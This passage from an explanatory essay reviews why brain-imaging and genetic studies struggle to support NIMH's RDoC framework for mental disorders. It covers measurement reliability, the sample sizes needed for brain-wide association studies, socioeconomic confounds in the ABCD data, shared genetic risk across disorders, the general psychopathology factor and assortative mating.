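fMRI is not inherently unreliable, but many findings about mental disorders, including the weak response to reward in patients with depression, come from the older kind of measure. Pain is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can apply a painful stimulus of known strength and train the measure to track it. They cannot similarly administer a known amount of loss or sustained threat. High reliability over a short interval also does not guarantee that a score will stay stable over the months in which a doctor would want to use it.

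Newer scans are somewhat more reliable than the 2020 average, at least in some studies. *The YOUth cohort study* reports ICCs of 0.44 and 0.52 for brain activity during a task in which people hold back a response, and 0.54 and 0.64 for an emotion task. In the first task, the same people's behaviour was more reliable than their scans, with an average ICC of 0.85. Scans of people at rest are no more reliable than task scans. The same study cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies, which found an average ICC of 0.29 for single connections between brain regions.

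### What unreliable measures cost

Unreliable measures weaken any correlation that researchers try to find between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that the brain's response to reward truly correlates with loss of pleasure at 0.30, and that the scan has a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaire 0.8. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17. They would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), but about 270 to detect one of 0.17. Imperfect reliability multiplies the required sample by roughly one divided by the product of the two reliabilities, here 1/0.32, or slightly more than three. Even a perfect correlation would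 appear as only 0.57 with these two measures.

Low reliability can also inflate published results. Random error sometimes pushes a correlation up, and in a small study only the inflated correlations reach significance. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the average published correlation can exceed the true one, even though error weakens correlations on average.

Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the result needs caution because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. Hedge and colleagues tried this on four tasks that many psychologists treat as measures of a single ability to control one's responses. Before correction, only the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks correlated significantly, at 0.52. Correction raised that correlation to 0.90, but several of the other corrected correlations were negative, which does not fit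 a single underlying ability. Noise explains part of the disagreement between tasks, but "response control" probably also covers more than one function.

The obvious remedy is to collect more data from each person. If every extra minute is as informative as the first, a measurement k times as long has this reliability:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Quadrupling the length of a scan with a reliability of 0.4 would raise its reliability to about 0.73. In the example above, researchers would then need about 150 people instead of 270, though they would use more than twice as much scanner time in total. For a single connection measured at rest, quadrupling the scan's length would raise the reliability from 0.29 to about 0.62.

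Lengthening a real task may improve reliability less than this. Elliott and colleagues found no evidence that longer tasks were more reliable, although comparing different tasks in tiny samples is a weak test. People also get used to a task. The tenth frightened face is less alarming than the first, so the later minutes may not measure quite the same thing. Longer scanning makes the measurements more usable when people's responses stay stable, but it does not fix a poorly chosen task. In *Striving toward translation*, Elliott, Knodt and Hariri (2021) still see considerable potential for fMRI in treating brain disorders, if researchers adopt more reliable measures.

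### What NIMH found about its own tasks

NIMH ran into these problems when it convened a workgroup to review the available tasks and recommend standard ones for the constructs in the matrix, according to Morris and colleagues. The workgroup recommended tasks for most of the constructs, but it found a shortage of data on test-retest reliability and of norms, meaning scores from large samples that show what is typical. Without norms, researchers cannot tell how unusual a patient's score is or set the cut-offs that Cuthbert and Insel compared to those for blood pressure.

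In 2018, six years after its workshops finished choosing the constructs, NIMH invited applications to improve existing tasks or develop new ones. Researchers had meanwhile been studying the constructs with whatever tasks they had. The weakness of these tasks is not unique to RDoC, since most of them predate it. But RDoC requires more of them than experimental psychology did, because it needs them to place individuals on a scale.

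### Whether the domains match the brain

Researchers can map functions onto the brain even when individuals' scores are unreliable, because averaging over many people cancels out much of the noise. They can therefore use average maps to test whether RDoC's domains correspond to real divisions in brain activity.

Quah and colleagues collected 84 whole-brain maps from 19 studies with 6,192 healthy participants. Each map showed activity during a task compared with a baseline. They assigned each map to a domain by matching the task's description to RDoC's definitions. About 70% of the maps belonged to cognitive systems and none to arousal and regulation, so they built their models on a more balanced set of 37 maps and kept the other 47 for testing.

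They used factor analysis, which finds a small number of underlying patterns, or factors, that explain why some maps resemble others. They compared four models. Two used the five remaining RDoC domains as factors, and two used eight factors that a computer had extracted from the maps. One model in each pair was a bifactor model, meaning it also had a general factor for activity common to almost all tasks.

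The RDoC domains did reasonably well on their own, as 32 of the 37 maps fitted the factor for their assigned domain. But the data-driven models fitted better, and the one with a general factor fitted best. After a penalty for complexity, the data-driven model without a general factor did best.

Data-driven factors should fit the data they were derived from, so the tests on new maps matter more. On the 47 held-out maps, the data-driven bifactor model again had the best fit on most measures, though it tied with the RDoC bifactor model on one. The data-driven model without a general factor fit these maps unexpectedly poorly. The team also tested models without a general factor on 36 maps rebuilt from published locations of peak activity, and there the data-driven model fit better than the RDoC model. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent for redrawing the domains but weaker for adding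 a general factor. The general factor may also partly reflect that most fMRI tasks use pictures, which activate the visual cortex whatever the task is about.

Some domains matched the data better than others. Sensorimotor maps fell almost entirely under one factor, and the maps for reward and social processes fell under relatively few. Cognitive maps spread across many factors, with attention and working memory each forming their own. The negative valence domain also lacked clear boundaries.

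This counts against the experts' domains more than against their constructs. The workshops had already listed attention and working memory as separate constructs, and the mistake, if it was one, was to group them under a single heading. That matters little for research on working memory alone, but a researcher who combines several cognitive tasks into a single "cognitive systems" score may be averaging unrelated things.

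Quah and colleagues acknowledge that no model fitted especially well and that they tested only one of RDoC's seven units of analysis. The data-driven factors also depend on which tasks researchers happened to run and share, so they cannot reveal a division that no task was designed to show.

In the follow-up preprint *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, Quah, Madsen and colleagues fitted models separately to each of 741 healthy adults who had done seven tasks in the scanner. They split the sample in two to check that the results held in both halves. In the first half, the data-driven models had an average error of 0.159 on a standard index, compared with 0.207 for the RDoC models. On another index, where 1 is a perfect fit, they scored 0.789, compared with 0.613. The data-driven models fit clearly better, but neither kind described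 individual brains well, since researchers usually want an error below about 0.08 and a fit above about 0.90.

In a revised version, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues added people with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Symptom severity was related to how closely a person's brain activity matched the data-driven patterns, but more weakly or not at all to its match with the RDoC patterns.

Measures other than scans give RDoC more support. In *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders*, researchers gave questionnaires and behavioural tests to patients with various disorders and to healthy people. Four RDoC domains (negative valence, positive valence, cognitive systems and social processes) fitted the results well, and better than a single factor did. But the researchers had to drop their items on reward valuation and some on responsiveness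 to reward because those contained too much error, and they compared the four domains only with simpler versions of the same scheme. When Quah, Pirzada and colleagues compared RDoC with data-driven models of behaviour, the data-driven models did better in both datasets.

Cuthbert and Insel meant their seventh pillar to accommodate results like these. But now that RDoC's leaders treat the matrix as a set of examples, individual teams can regroup their tasks as they like, and it is less clear who would redraw the domains for everyone.

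## How many people a brain-symptom link requires

Whichever domains researchers choose, they have to link what they measure to patients' symptoms. With brain scans, they usually do this in a brain-wide association study, which correlates differences between people's scans with differences in their traits or symptoms. Most of these studies have been small. An hour of scanning costs about $1,000, and the median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants.

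In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues worked out how large the samples need to be by running such studies on three of the largest collections of brain scans.

### From a scan to a correlation

Their main dataset came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows children across the United States. The steps were these:

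1. **Scan each person.** The children, aged nine and ten, lay in the scanner for 20 minutes with their eyes open. The team discarded the moments when a child's head moved and kept the 3,928 children who had at least eight minutes of usable data.
2. **Turn the scan into numbers.** The team divided the brain into 394 regions and measured the connection between each pair, which gives 77,421 connections per child. They also measured the thickness of the cortex at 59,412 points.
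3. **Score the symptoms.** Parents filled in the Child Behavior Checklist, a standard questionnaire about emotional and behavioural problems, which gives a total score.
4. **Correlate.** For each connection, the team calculated the correlation with the symptom score across all the children. They did the same for cognitive tests and other measures, 41 in all.
5. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 77,421 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 3,900 significant results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Marek and colleagues set their strictest threshold at one in ten million.
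6. **Repeat the analysis on new people.** The team split the children into two halves matched for age, sex, family income and other characteristics. A link replicated if it had the same sign and passed the same threshold in both halves.

They checked the results against two other datasets, which differ from ABCD in almost every practical respect:

| Dataset | People | Ages | Minutes of scanning at rest | Reliability of the connection measure |
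|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (US children) | 11,874 | 9 to 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Human Connectome Project (US adults) | 1,200 | 22 to 35 | 60 | 0.79 |
| UK Biobank (British adults) | 35,735 | 40 to 69 | 6 | 0.39 |

The correlations were tiny, with a median absolute value of 0.01 in the ABCD data, about what chance would produce in a sample of 3,928. The top 1% were above 0.06. The largest that replicated was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people's scores. When the team cut all three datasets to 900 people, the cutoff for the top 1% of correlations with cognitive ability was similar in each (0.09 to 0.12), so neither the children's age nor the choice of scanner explains the result. Measuring brain activity during tasks, which RDoC researchers often prefer, gave no stronger correlations than scanning at rest.

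Unreliable measurement explains only part of this. The symptom questionnaire had a reliability of 0.94 and the cognitive tests 0.90. By Spearman's formula, a perfectly reliable scan and test would raise the largest correlation from 0.16 to about 0.24.

Brain measures were also more strongly linked to cognitive ability than to symptoms, although the symptom questionnaire was at least as reliable as the cognitive tests. This is a difficulty for RDoC, which ultimately has to explain symptoms.

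### The sample-size formula

The number of people that a study needs to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it is real. Atanh stretches the scale of correlations slightly so that chance errors have a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. The formula gives the sample size at which the true correlation, on this scale, lies 2.8 of these standard deviations from zero.

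For a correlation of 0.1, atanh r is 0.1003. Dividing 2.8 by 0.1003 gives 27.9, and squaring that gives about 779, so the study needs about 780 people. For a correlation of 0.06, the smallest in Marek and colleagues' top 1%, atanh r is 0.0601, and the same steps give about 2,200 people, the same figure Marek and colleagues reached.

Both figures are for a single test. A researcher who searches the whole brain runs many tests and has to correct for all of them. At a threshold of one in ten million, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 5.33, which gives about 10,500 people for a correlation of 0.06. Marek and colleagues estimate 9,500.

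Suppose an RDoC team recruits 120 people from a mood clinic and the surrounding community, a respectable sample for a scanning study. Even if it tested only one connection, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, about a 40% chance for 0.16, and about a 20% chance for 0.1. Marek and colleagues could not replicate any single correlation as large as 0.25.

### Why small studies report large effects

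Small studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. Unreliable measures can inflate published results in the same way, but the inflation becomes extreme when the true correlations are this small.

In a study of 25 people, an observed correlation must be at least 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.06, any significant result therefore overstates the strength of the link more than sixfold. Chance errors are so large in a sample of this size that the observed correlation would have the wrong sign in about 39% of such studies, and in about one in five of those with significant results.

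Marek and colleagues saw the same thing in real data when they drew random subsamples from the full dataset. With 25 children, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation was plus or minus 0.52, and two subsamples could lead to opposite conclusions about the same link. Even with 1,000 children, the analysis missed 75% to 100% of the real links, depending on the threshold, and half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size.

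Correcting for multiple tests is normally good practice, but it makes the overestimate worse. In a sample of 1,000, a correlation must reach about 0.06 to pass the ordinary 5% threshold and about 0.17 to pass a threshold of one in ten million. The stricter threshold removes false positives, but a true correlation of 0.06 can then pass only if chance nearly triples it in the sample.

The next team plans its study around the published results. If the published correlation is 0.40, the formula gives a required sample of 47 people. If the true correlation is 0.06, a study of 47 people has about a 6% chance of finding a significant link in the right direction. In Marek and colleagues' data, about 5% of significant links replicated in samples below 500, and still only 25% replicated with 1,964 children in each half.

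### Whether moderate samples can be enough

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies), accepted all this for studies that test one connection at a time. Their objection concerned multivariate models, which predict a person's score from thousands of connections at once. Marek and colleagues had also tested such models. Their best model predicted scores for acquired knowledge with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But on average, their models' predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the scores of the people they were trained on, and only 0.17 with those of new people.

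Spisak and colleagues pointed out that nobody should use the first figure as an estimate, because a complex model can always fit its own training data. The standard method is cross-validation, in which researchers train a model on part of the sample, test it on the rest, and rotate the parts. Spisak and colleagues used cross-validation and a different algorithm to analyse scans of about 1,000 adults in the Human Connectome Project. They found that samples of 75 to 500 were enough for five of the six measures they tried. The exception was the flanker task, which Hedge and colleagues had already found to be a poor measure of individuals.

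The original team, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023), replied to Spisak and colleagues' comment. They ran the comment's own code on children in the ABCD study, for 64 pairings of a brain measure with a cognitive or mental health score. With 1,000 children for training and 1,000 for testing, 31% of the links replicated. With 500 in each group, 14% did, and with 75, none did. They also noted that the six measures in Spisak and colleagues' analysis were age and five cognitive scores that correlate with one another, and none was a measure of symptoms. They concluded that more than 1,000 people are necessary for complex mental health outcomes.

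They were less impressed by cross-validation, which they described as another way of testing on new people, equivalent to their own split into halves. Cross-validation can also mislead. In a competition to identify autism from brain scans, cross-validated results improved the longer researchers worked with the data, but the models with the best cross-validated results did worse on data the organisers had held back.

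Spisak and colleagues are right that there is no universal minimum, because the required number depends on the size of the effect. A few hundred people may be enough for general cognitive ability, but the evidence for symptoms is much less encouraging. A second difficulty for RDoC is that a successful prediction does not identify a circuit. In Marek and colleagues' analysis, the weights the models gave to different connections varied from sample to sample even with about 2,000 children. A doctor might be able to use such a model, but a scientist could not tell from its weights which circuit had gone wrong.

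### Getting more from each participant

A correlation depends on how much people in the sample differ, so researchers can make it larger by choosing whom to scan. For example, they can give a cheap questionnaire to thousands of people and scan mostly those with very high or very low scores. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,695 scans from 63 studies and then tested different ways of sampling. In UK Biobank data, replicating the link between age and the brain's total grey matter took about 200 people with a bell-shaped spread of ages, but fewer than 100 when the sample included extra people at both ends.

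Age is an easy case because it has a large effect on the brain, so Kang and colleagues repeated the exercise on the ABCD data with cognitive scores, symptoms and traits such as body mass index. For more than half of the links, the better sampling made the effect at least 1.4 times as large and cut the number of people needed by a factor of more than 1.8. Dividing by 1.8 would reduce the 2,200 people needed for a correlation of 0.06 to about 1,200.

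This design has a particular drawback for RDoC because it leaves few people in the middle of the range, where a tipping point of the kind Cuthbert and Insel describe would appear. Kang and colleagues warn that it can also miss a U-shaped relationship, and they suggest that researchers who suspect one spread participants evenly across the range.

Scanning the same people again helps less consistently. In a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, a second scan more than doubled the size of the effect of age on grey matter. Among the ABCD children, adding later scans often weakened the links between brain structure and other measures, because changes in a child's scores over the years were not associated with changes in the brain. The usual statistical models average differences between children with changes within each child, which dilutes the links found between children. Kang and colleagues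 recommend estimating the between-child and within-child links separately.

The other way to get more from each participant is to scan for longer. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of 76 traits across nine datasets. It found that for scans of up to 20 minutes, doubling the scan time improves accuracy almost as much as doubling the number of people. After that the benefit of extra time falls, because a longer scan reduces the error in each person's measurements but not the error that comes from having few people. With 200 adults and 14-minute scans, for example, accuracy in predicting cognitive ability was 0.33. Increasing the scans to 58 minutes raised it to 0.40, while increasing the sample to 700 raised it to 0.45.

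Recruiting and testing each participant also costs money, so the cheapest design usually balances the number of participants against scan length. On average, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. For connections involving deeper brain regions, such as the amygdala and ventral striatum, the most cost-effective scans were about twice as long.

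Even with 30-minute scans, a study needs about 900 people to reach 80% of the maximum possible accuracy and about 2,500 to reach 90%. Those studies would cost about $675,000 and $1.9 million at one of the price levels that Ooi and colleagues consider, $500 an hour for the scanner and $500 per person in other costs. The maximum accuracy is not high either, and they fitted their model only to traits that scans could predict to some extent. In the ABCD data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores never reached 0.1 for 14 of the 37 measures.

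### What the scans may be picking up

A larger sample makes a correlation more trustworthy but does not show what causes it. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek et al., *Science*, June 2026) reported that the strongest correlations in the ABCD data are with children's living circumstances, rather than with cognition or symptoms.

The team correlated brain connections with 649 variables, including family income, sleep, screen time, cognitive tests and symptoms, in 2,316 children, and repeated the analysis in another 2,263. The strongest correlation, 0.24, was with an index of social and economic opportunities in a child's neighbourhood. Of the 40 variables with the strongest correlations, 37 were socioeconomic and the other three concerned sleep and screen time. The ranking was much the same in the second group.

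The link with total symptoms was less than half as strong, at about 0.10. That is barely more than chance would produce, since the largest of 55,278 independent random correlations in a sample of this size would be about 0.09. (Real connections are not independent of one another, so the chance figure should be somewhat lower.)

IQ looked more promising, with a strongest correlation of 0.16, but the team found good reasons to doubt that the correlations reflected IQ itself. The connections involved were mainly in regions for movement and the senses, not in the frontal and parietal regions that people use for reasoning. They also closely matched the pattern of connections linked to neighbourhood. When the team adjusted for neighbourhood, 95% of the links with IQ weakened, and about 70% were no longer significant.

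Next, the team trained models to predict IQ from scans using only children from well-off neighbourhoods, and tested them on children from all neighbourhoods. The correlation between predicted and actual IQ was 0.01. Models trained only on children from poorer neighbourhoods reached 0.30, the same as models trained on all children. The models trained to predict IQ were better at predicting neighbourhood than IQ. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, where a model learns something easier that correlates with its target.

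Neighbourhood is a confound, a third factor that can make two things look directly linked when they are not. Suppose the patients with depression in a study live in poorer areas and sleep worse than the healthy volunteers. Researchers might find that the patients' sensory and motor connections differ and conclude that they have found a circuit for depression, when the difference has more to do with where people live and how they sleep. Later studies that recruited in the same way would replicate the finding, and a sample of 10,000 would only make it look more certain.

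The confound could also distort results for symptoms, but this has not yet been shown. The pattern for total symptoms did not significantly match the neighbourhood pattern, and symptoms correlated only weakly with neighbourhood (−0.09, compared with 0.31 for IQ). Marek and his team suggest that symptoms may seem less closely linked to the brain than IQ does because the confound inflates their link less. If so, cognitive ability, which gives the most optimistic sample sizes, is a misleading guide to how well scans can predict anything else. Spisak and colleagues studied a different group of people, so the finding may not apply to their results.

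The ABCD study also sampled ordinary children, whereas patients and volunteers in a clinical study may differ much more in income, sleep and medication. The neighbourhood pattern resembled the effect of stimulants, so a team that compared medicated ADHD patients with unmedicated volunteers could mistake the drug's effect for the disorder's.

Researchers cannot solve this just by adjusting for income. Poverty may cause mental illness partly through lost sleep and stress. The sensory and motor pattern would then be part of how people become ill, and adjusting for income would remove a real cause. Researchers cannot tell from a correlation whether this is happening or income is a confound. WashU Medicine, the team's institution, says apparent brain differences in cognitive ability more likely reflect fatigue and chronic stress than a difference in intellectual capacity. The evidence against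 a direct link with IQ is strong, but the sleep and stress explanation rests mostly on similarities between brain maps. The team calls for trials that improve children's sleep or reduce their stress and follow the same children over time.

### Studies that need fewer people

The argument for using thousands of participants applies to studies of ordinary differences between people. Marek and colleagues said in 2022 that other kinds of brain imaging can work with small samples, and Spisak and colleagues agreed. Averaging the scans of 25 people gives an accurate map of how the brain is typically organised, and scanning one person repeatedly can give a precise map of that person's brain.

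Studies that cause or make use of a large change also need fewer people. When an injury destroys one brain region and the patient loses a specific ability, the effect can be obvious in a handful of cases. When researchers scan the same people before and after a drug, therapy or brain stimulation, they compare each person with themselves, so stable differences in income or upbringing cancel out. If the treatment shifts a brain measure by an average of half the standard deviation of people's changes, researchers need only about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

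These designs suit the sixth step, acting on a circuit to see whether the patient gets better, more than the third. Unlike correlations, they can show that changing a circuit changes a symptom. But they do not show that people with the symptom usually have something wrong with that circuit, because a treatment may help by compensating for a fault elsewhere.

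## Shared genes and the general psychopathology factor

Psychiatric geneticists ran into the problem of tiny effects before brain imagers did, and responded by pooling samples, first from tens of thousands of patients and eventually from more than a million. Genes are one of RDoC's units of analysis, and critics of the DSM often cite the genetic results as evidence that its categories do not match the biology.

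### How the genetic studies work

People have different chemical letters at millions of single positions in their DNA. Geneticists call each of these positions a SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism). In a genome-wide association study, they compare patients with healthy controls at each position and look for letters that are more common among the patients.

Suppose that at one position in the genome, the letter A makes up 30% of the controls' copies and 32% of the patients'. Each copy of A is associated with about 10% higher odds of having the disorder. After a Bonferroni correction for about a million tests, the significance threshold is 5 in 100 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the association at that threshold, researchers need about 21,000 patients and the same number of controls.

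DNA is easier to study than brain activity in some ways. Laboratories read it with very few errors, and neither an illness nor its treatment changes the DNA a person inherited. Antipsychotic drugs therefore cannot cause a link between a SNP and schizophrenia, though they could cause a difference in brain scans.

A single variant is almost useless to a doctor. Mental disorders are polygenic, which *Schizophrenia polygenic risk scores in youth mental health* explains as risk that comes from hundreds or thousands of common variants with small effects, rare variants with larger ones, or both. Researchers add up the common variants in a polygenic risk score:

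score = sum over all variants of (number of risk copies × effect of one copy)

A team can estimate the effects of genetic variants from patients with schizophrenia and use them to calculate a risk score for people with bipolar disorder. If those people score higher than healthy controls, the two disorders share some genetic risk.

A genetic correlation measures how similar the genetic influences on two disorders are. Roughly, researchers list every variant's effect on one disorder beside its effect on the other, and estimate how closely the two lists match after allowing for chance error. A correlation of 1 means that the same variants raise both risks in the same proportions. Disorders with a correlation of 0 can still share variants, because those that raise both risks may cancel out those that raise one and lower the other.

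### From 33,000 patients to a million

The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that pools genetic data, published its first comparison in *Identification of risk loci with shared effects on five major psychiatric disorders* (2013). The study compared 33,332 patients who had autism, ADHD, bipolar disorder, major depression or schizophrenia with 27,888 controls. Four locations in the DNA passed the threshold for statistical significance, and two of them were in genes that help regulate calcium in brain cells. Jordan Smoller, one of the researchers, told the medical news outlet Healio (2013) that the calcium genes might offer a treatment target for a range of disorders.

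A companion paper, *Genetic relationship between five psychiatric disorders estimated from genome-wide SNPs* (2013), estimated that common variants explain 17% to 29% of the differences in people's susceptibility to these disorders. Schizophrenia and autism had a genetic correlation of only 0.16. To check the method, the team also tested Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and found no significant genetic correlation with the psychiatric disorders.

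By 2019 the consortium had data on 232,964 patients across eight disorders and 494,162 controls. In *Genomic relationships, novel loci, and pleiotropic mechanisms across eight psychiatric disorders*, it reported more than a hundred locations in the genome that affect more than one disorder.

Overlap on this scale would mean less if all brain disorders had it. In 2018, the Brainstorm Consortium compared psychiatric with neurological disorders and found that genetic risks are more alike among the psychiatric ones, as Dukart, Lotter and colleagues (2026) note in *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry*. This may be because neurologists have drawn their categories closer to the causes or because psychiatric disorders have more causes in common, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

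The newest study is much the largest. In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,056,201 cases. They used factor analysis on the genetic correlations and found that five factors fitted best:

| Genetic factor | Disorders that define it |
|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia nervosa and obsessive-compulsive disorder; more weakly, Tourette's syndrome and anxiety disorders |
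| Schizophrenia-bipolar | Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism and ADHD; more weakly, Tourette's syndrome |
| Internalizing | Major depression, anxiety disorders and PTSD |
| Substance use | Opioid, cannabis and alcohol use disorders and nicotine dependence; more weakly, ADHD |

They linked 238 locations in the genome to at least one factor. On average, the factors explained about two-thirds of the part of a disorder's genetic variance that is due to common variants. In the 2013 estimates, common variants accounted for less than a third of people's differences in susceptibility.

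Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder each had a loading of 0.82 on their factor, where a loading is the correlation between a disorder and a factor. The model therefore implies a genetic correlation between them of about 0.67 (0.82 × 0.82). The genetic correlation between schizophrenia in one group of patients and schizophrenia in another is 0.95, so the two disorders are genetically similar but distinguishable.

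The same comparison gives a lower figure for depression, whose genetic correlation with itself across groups of patients is only 0.76. This may be partly because studies identify depression in different ways and doctors agree poorly on the diagnosis.

Which disorders belong to which factor is also less settled than the table suggests. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* describes an earlier model of 11 disorders with four factors. That model placed PTSD under both the neurodevelopmental and internalizing factors, and alcohol use disorder under three factors. With more data and more substance use disorders, Grotzinger and colleagues later placed PTSD under one factor and alcohol use disorder under a new one.

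Genes linked to the schizophrenia-bipolar factor tend to be active in excitatory neurons, which stimulate other nerve cells. Those linked to the internalizing factor are more consistently active in oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres. These findings are clues to mechanism, but both cell types are found throughout the brain, whereas RDoC's constructs depend on particular circuits.

### Deriving a general factor

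The five genetic factors correlate with one another, most strongly the internalizing and substance use factors, at 0.60. Psychologists had already seen this pattern in symptoms, where people with more of one kind tend to have more of every other kind. This is the comorbidity that clinicians complain about.

Researchers often sort symptoms into three broad groups, or spectra. Internalizing includes depression and anxiety, externalizing includes antisocial behaviour and drug use, and thought disorder includes psychosis and mania. According to *Beyond the p factor*, internalizing correlates with externalizing at about 0.5 and with thought disorder at about 0.6. Suppose the third correlation, between externalizing and thought disorder, is also 0.5.

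Now suppose that one underlying factor is the only reason the spectra correlate. The correlation between any two spectra must then equal the product of their loadings on that factor:

- internalizing × externalizing = 0.5
- internalizing × thought disorder = 0.6
- externalizing × thought disorder = 0.5

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the square of the internalizing loading, 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the loading is about 0.77. The thought disorder loading is also about 0.77, and the externalizing loading is about 0.65. This underlying factor is called the general psychopathology factor, or p.

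The solution's exact match to all three correlations is no evidence for p, because a model with three free loadings can match almost any three positive correlations. A model with p above the three spectra and a model in which the spectra merely correlate predict the same correlations, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

In 2014, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues analysed interviews from the long-running Dunedin study, whose researchers ask the members every few years about their symptoms over the past year. The analysis ran from adolescence to midlife and included how long disorders lasted and which ones followed others. They concluded that one general factor described the data better than the three spectra. *What we have changed our minds about* reports that people with higher scores on this factor, called p, also had more impairment in daily life, more mental illness in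 the family, worse childhoods and signs of poorer brain function early in life.

### What p might be

These findings establish that p predicts important things. They do not establish that p is a thing inside people that causes their symptoms.

Part of the argument has been about statistics. Researchers usually model p with a bifactor model, which has specific factors such as internalizing beside the general one. Quah and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to brain maps. Bifactor models are flexible, so they tend to fit well whether or not they are true. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023), in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, accept that researchers came to confuse the idea of p with the bifactor model. They tried several models on data from a long-running study of twins and found that p performed similarly in all of them. So the score does not depend much on the choice of model,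 but its interpretation is still open.

*Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories of what p represents: a tendency toward negative emotions, a tendency to act rashly on emotions, disordered thinking, low cognitive ability, and impairment. The first four would be causes of disorder, or at least vulnerabilities to it, while impairment would be more like an index of severity.

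A survey of physical illness would probably yield a general factor too, because people with diabetes have more heart and kidney disease, and old age and poverty make most illnesses more common. A hospital could use that factor to predict who will need a bed, but the factor would be no reason to look for a single organ behind all the illnesses. Symptoms can also cause one another. Someone who cannot sleep may become depressed and start drinking, and would then score high on several scales without any common cause.

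Genetic evidence favours a partial common cause, mostly for depression and anxiety. Grotzinger and colleagues fitted a model that placed p above the five factors. Internalizing loaded on p at 0.95, and the other four loaded between 0.50 and 0.63. In another analysis, *The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating*, the depression score loaded at 0.75 on a general factor drawn from 11 polygenic scores, and the schizophrenia score loaded at only 0.17.

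If p were a single cause, a genetic variant that acts through it should also affect the disorders in proportion to their loadings on p. Grotzinger and colleagues found 160 locations in the genome linked to p, but also 117 where the effects on the five factors differed too much to fit this pattern. Only 33 locations failed to fit the model without p. They concluded that p alone cannot explain the disorders' shared risk. The traits with the strongest genetic correlations with p were suicide attempts (0.87), self-harm (0.74), neuroticism (0.64) and loneliness (0.62). These correlations would fit either a tendency to distress or an index of severity.

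For most purposes, it seems safest to treat p as a useful summary score with some genetic basis. But p creates a problem for RDoC's third step, linking a measurement to symptoms, because a brain measure related to depression may be related to being unwell in general. Researchers can check this by measuring other symptoms in the same people, but studies of a single disorder often do not.

### Whether shared genes refute the diagnoses

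Two illnesses can share a cause and still be distinct, so results like these do not by themselves show that the DSM's categories are wrong. Smoking causes lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease, and doctors have good reasons to diagnose them separately. PTSD and depression share most of their genetic risk from common variants, but PTSD by definition follows a traumatic event, which matters for treatment regardless of genetics.

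The studies also depend on the DSM more than they seem to, because they start from its diagnoses or similar ones. Geneticists compare people diagnosed with depression to people without that diagnosis. They can find that two diagnoses overlap, but they cannot easily find a better grouping that cuts across both. An overlap might come from all the patients or from a few. In people of European ancestry, for example, Grotzinger and colleagues put the genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia at 0.22. In people of East Asian ancestry it was 0.45, and the difference came from a single group of patients with severe, recurrent depression.

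*A polygenic p factor for major psychiatric disorders* acknowledges the same problem. ADHD grouped with different disorders depending on the method of analysis, and the team suggested that the level below p may stay unclear until researchers build up from symptoms instead of diagnoses.

#### Who has children with whom

People do not choose their partners at random, although the standard methods assume they do. Suppose that people with ADHD often have children with people who have depression. Their children inherit risk variants for both disorders, so the two look genetically related even if no variant affects both. Geneticists call this pattern of partner choice cross-trait assortative mating.

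Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits with unrelated genetic effects and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. The most common method gave a genetic correlation estimate of 0.21 after one generation and 0.44 after three, although the correct value was 0.

Border and colleagues used the correlations between partners in 373,283 Danish couples to estimate how much of the published overlap between six psychiatric disorders could arise in this way. The average was 29% after five generations, with 21% for anxiety and depression and 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia. For ADHD and depression, three generations of such mating plus a 5% rate of misdiagnosis reproduced nearly the whole published correlation. They stress that these projections depend on many assumptions,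 such as stable mating patterns over generations. They also found that the overlap between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is too large for such mating to explain.

Mating patterns can also inflate p. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports that partners' mental conditions correlated almost as strongly when the conditions differed (a median of 0.13) as when they were the same (0.14). If people with poor mental health of any kind tend to pair up, their children will inherit risks for different disorders, and all the disorders will seem related.

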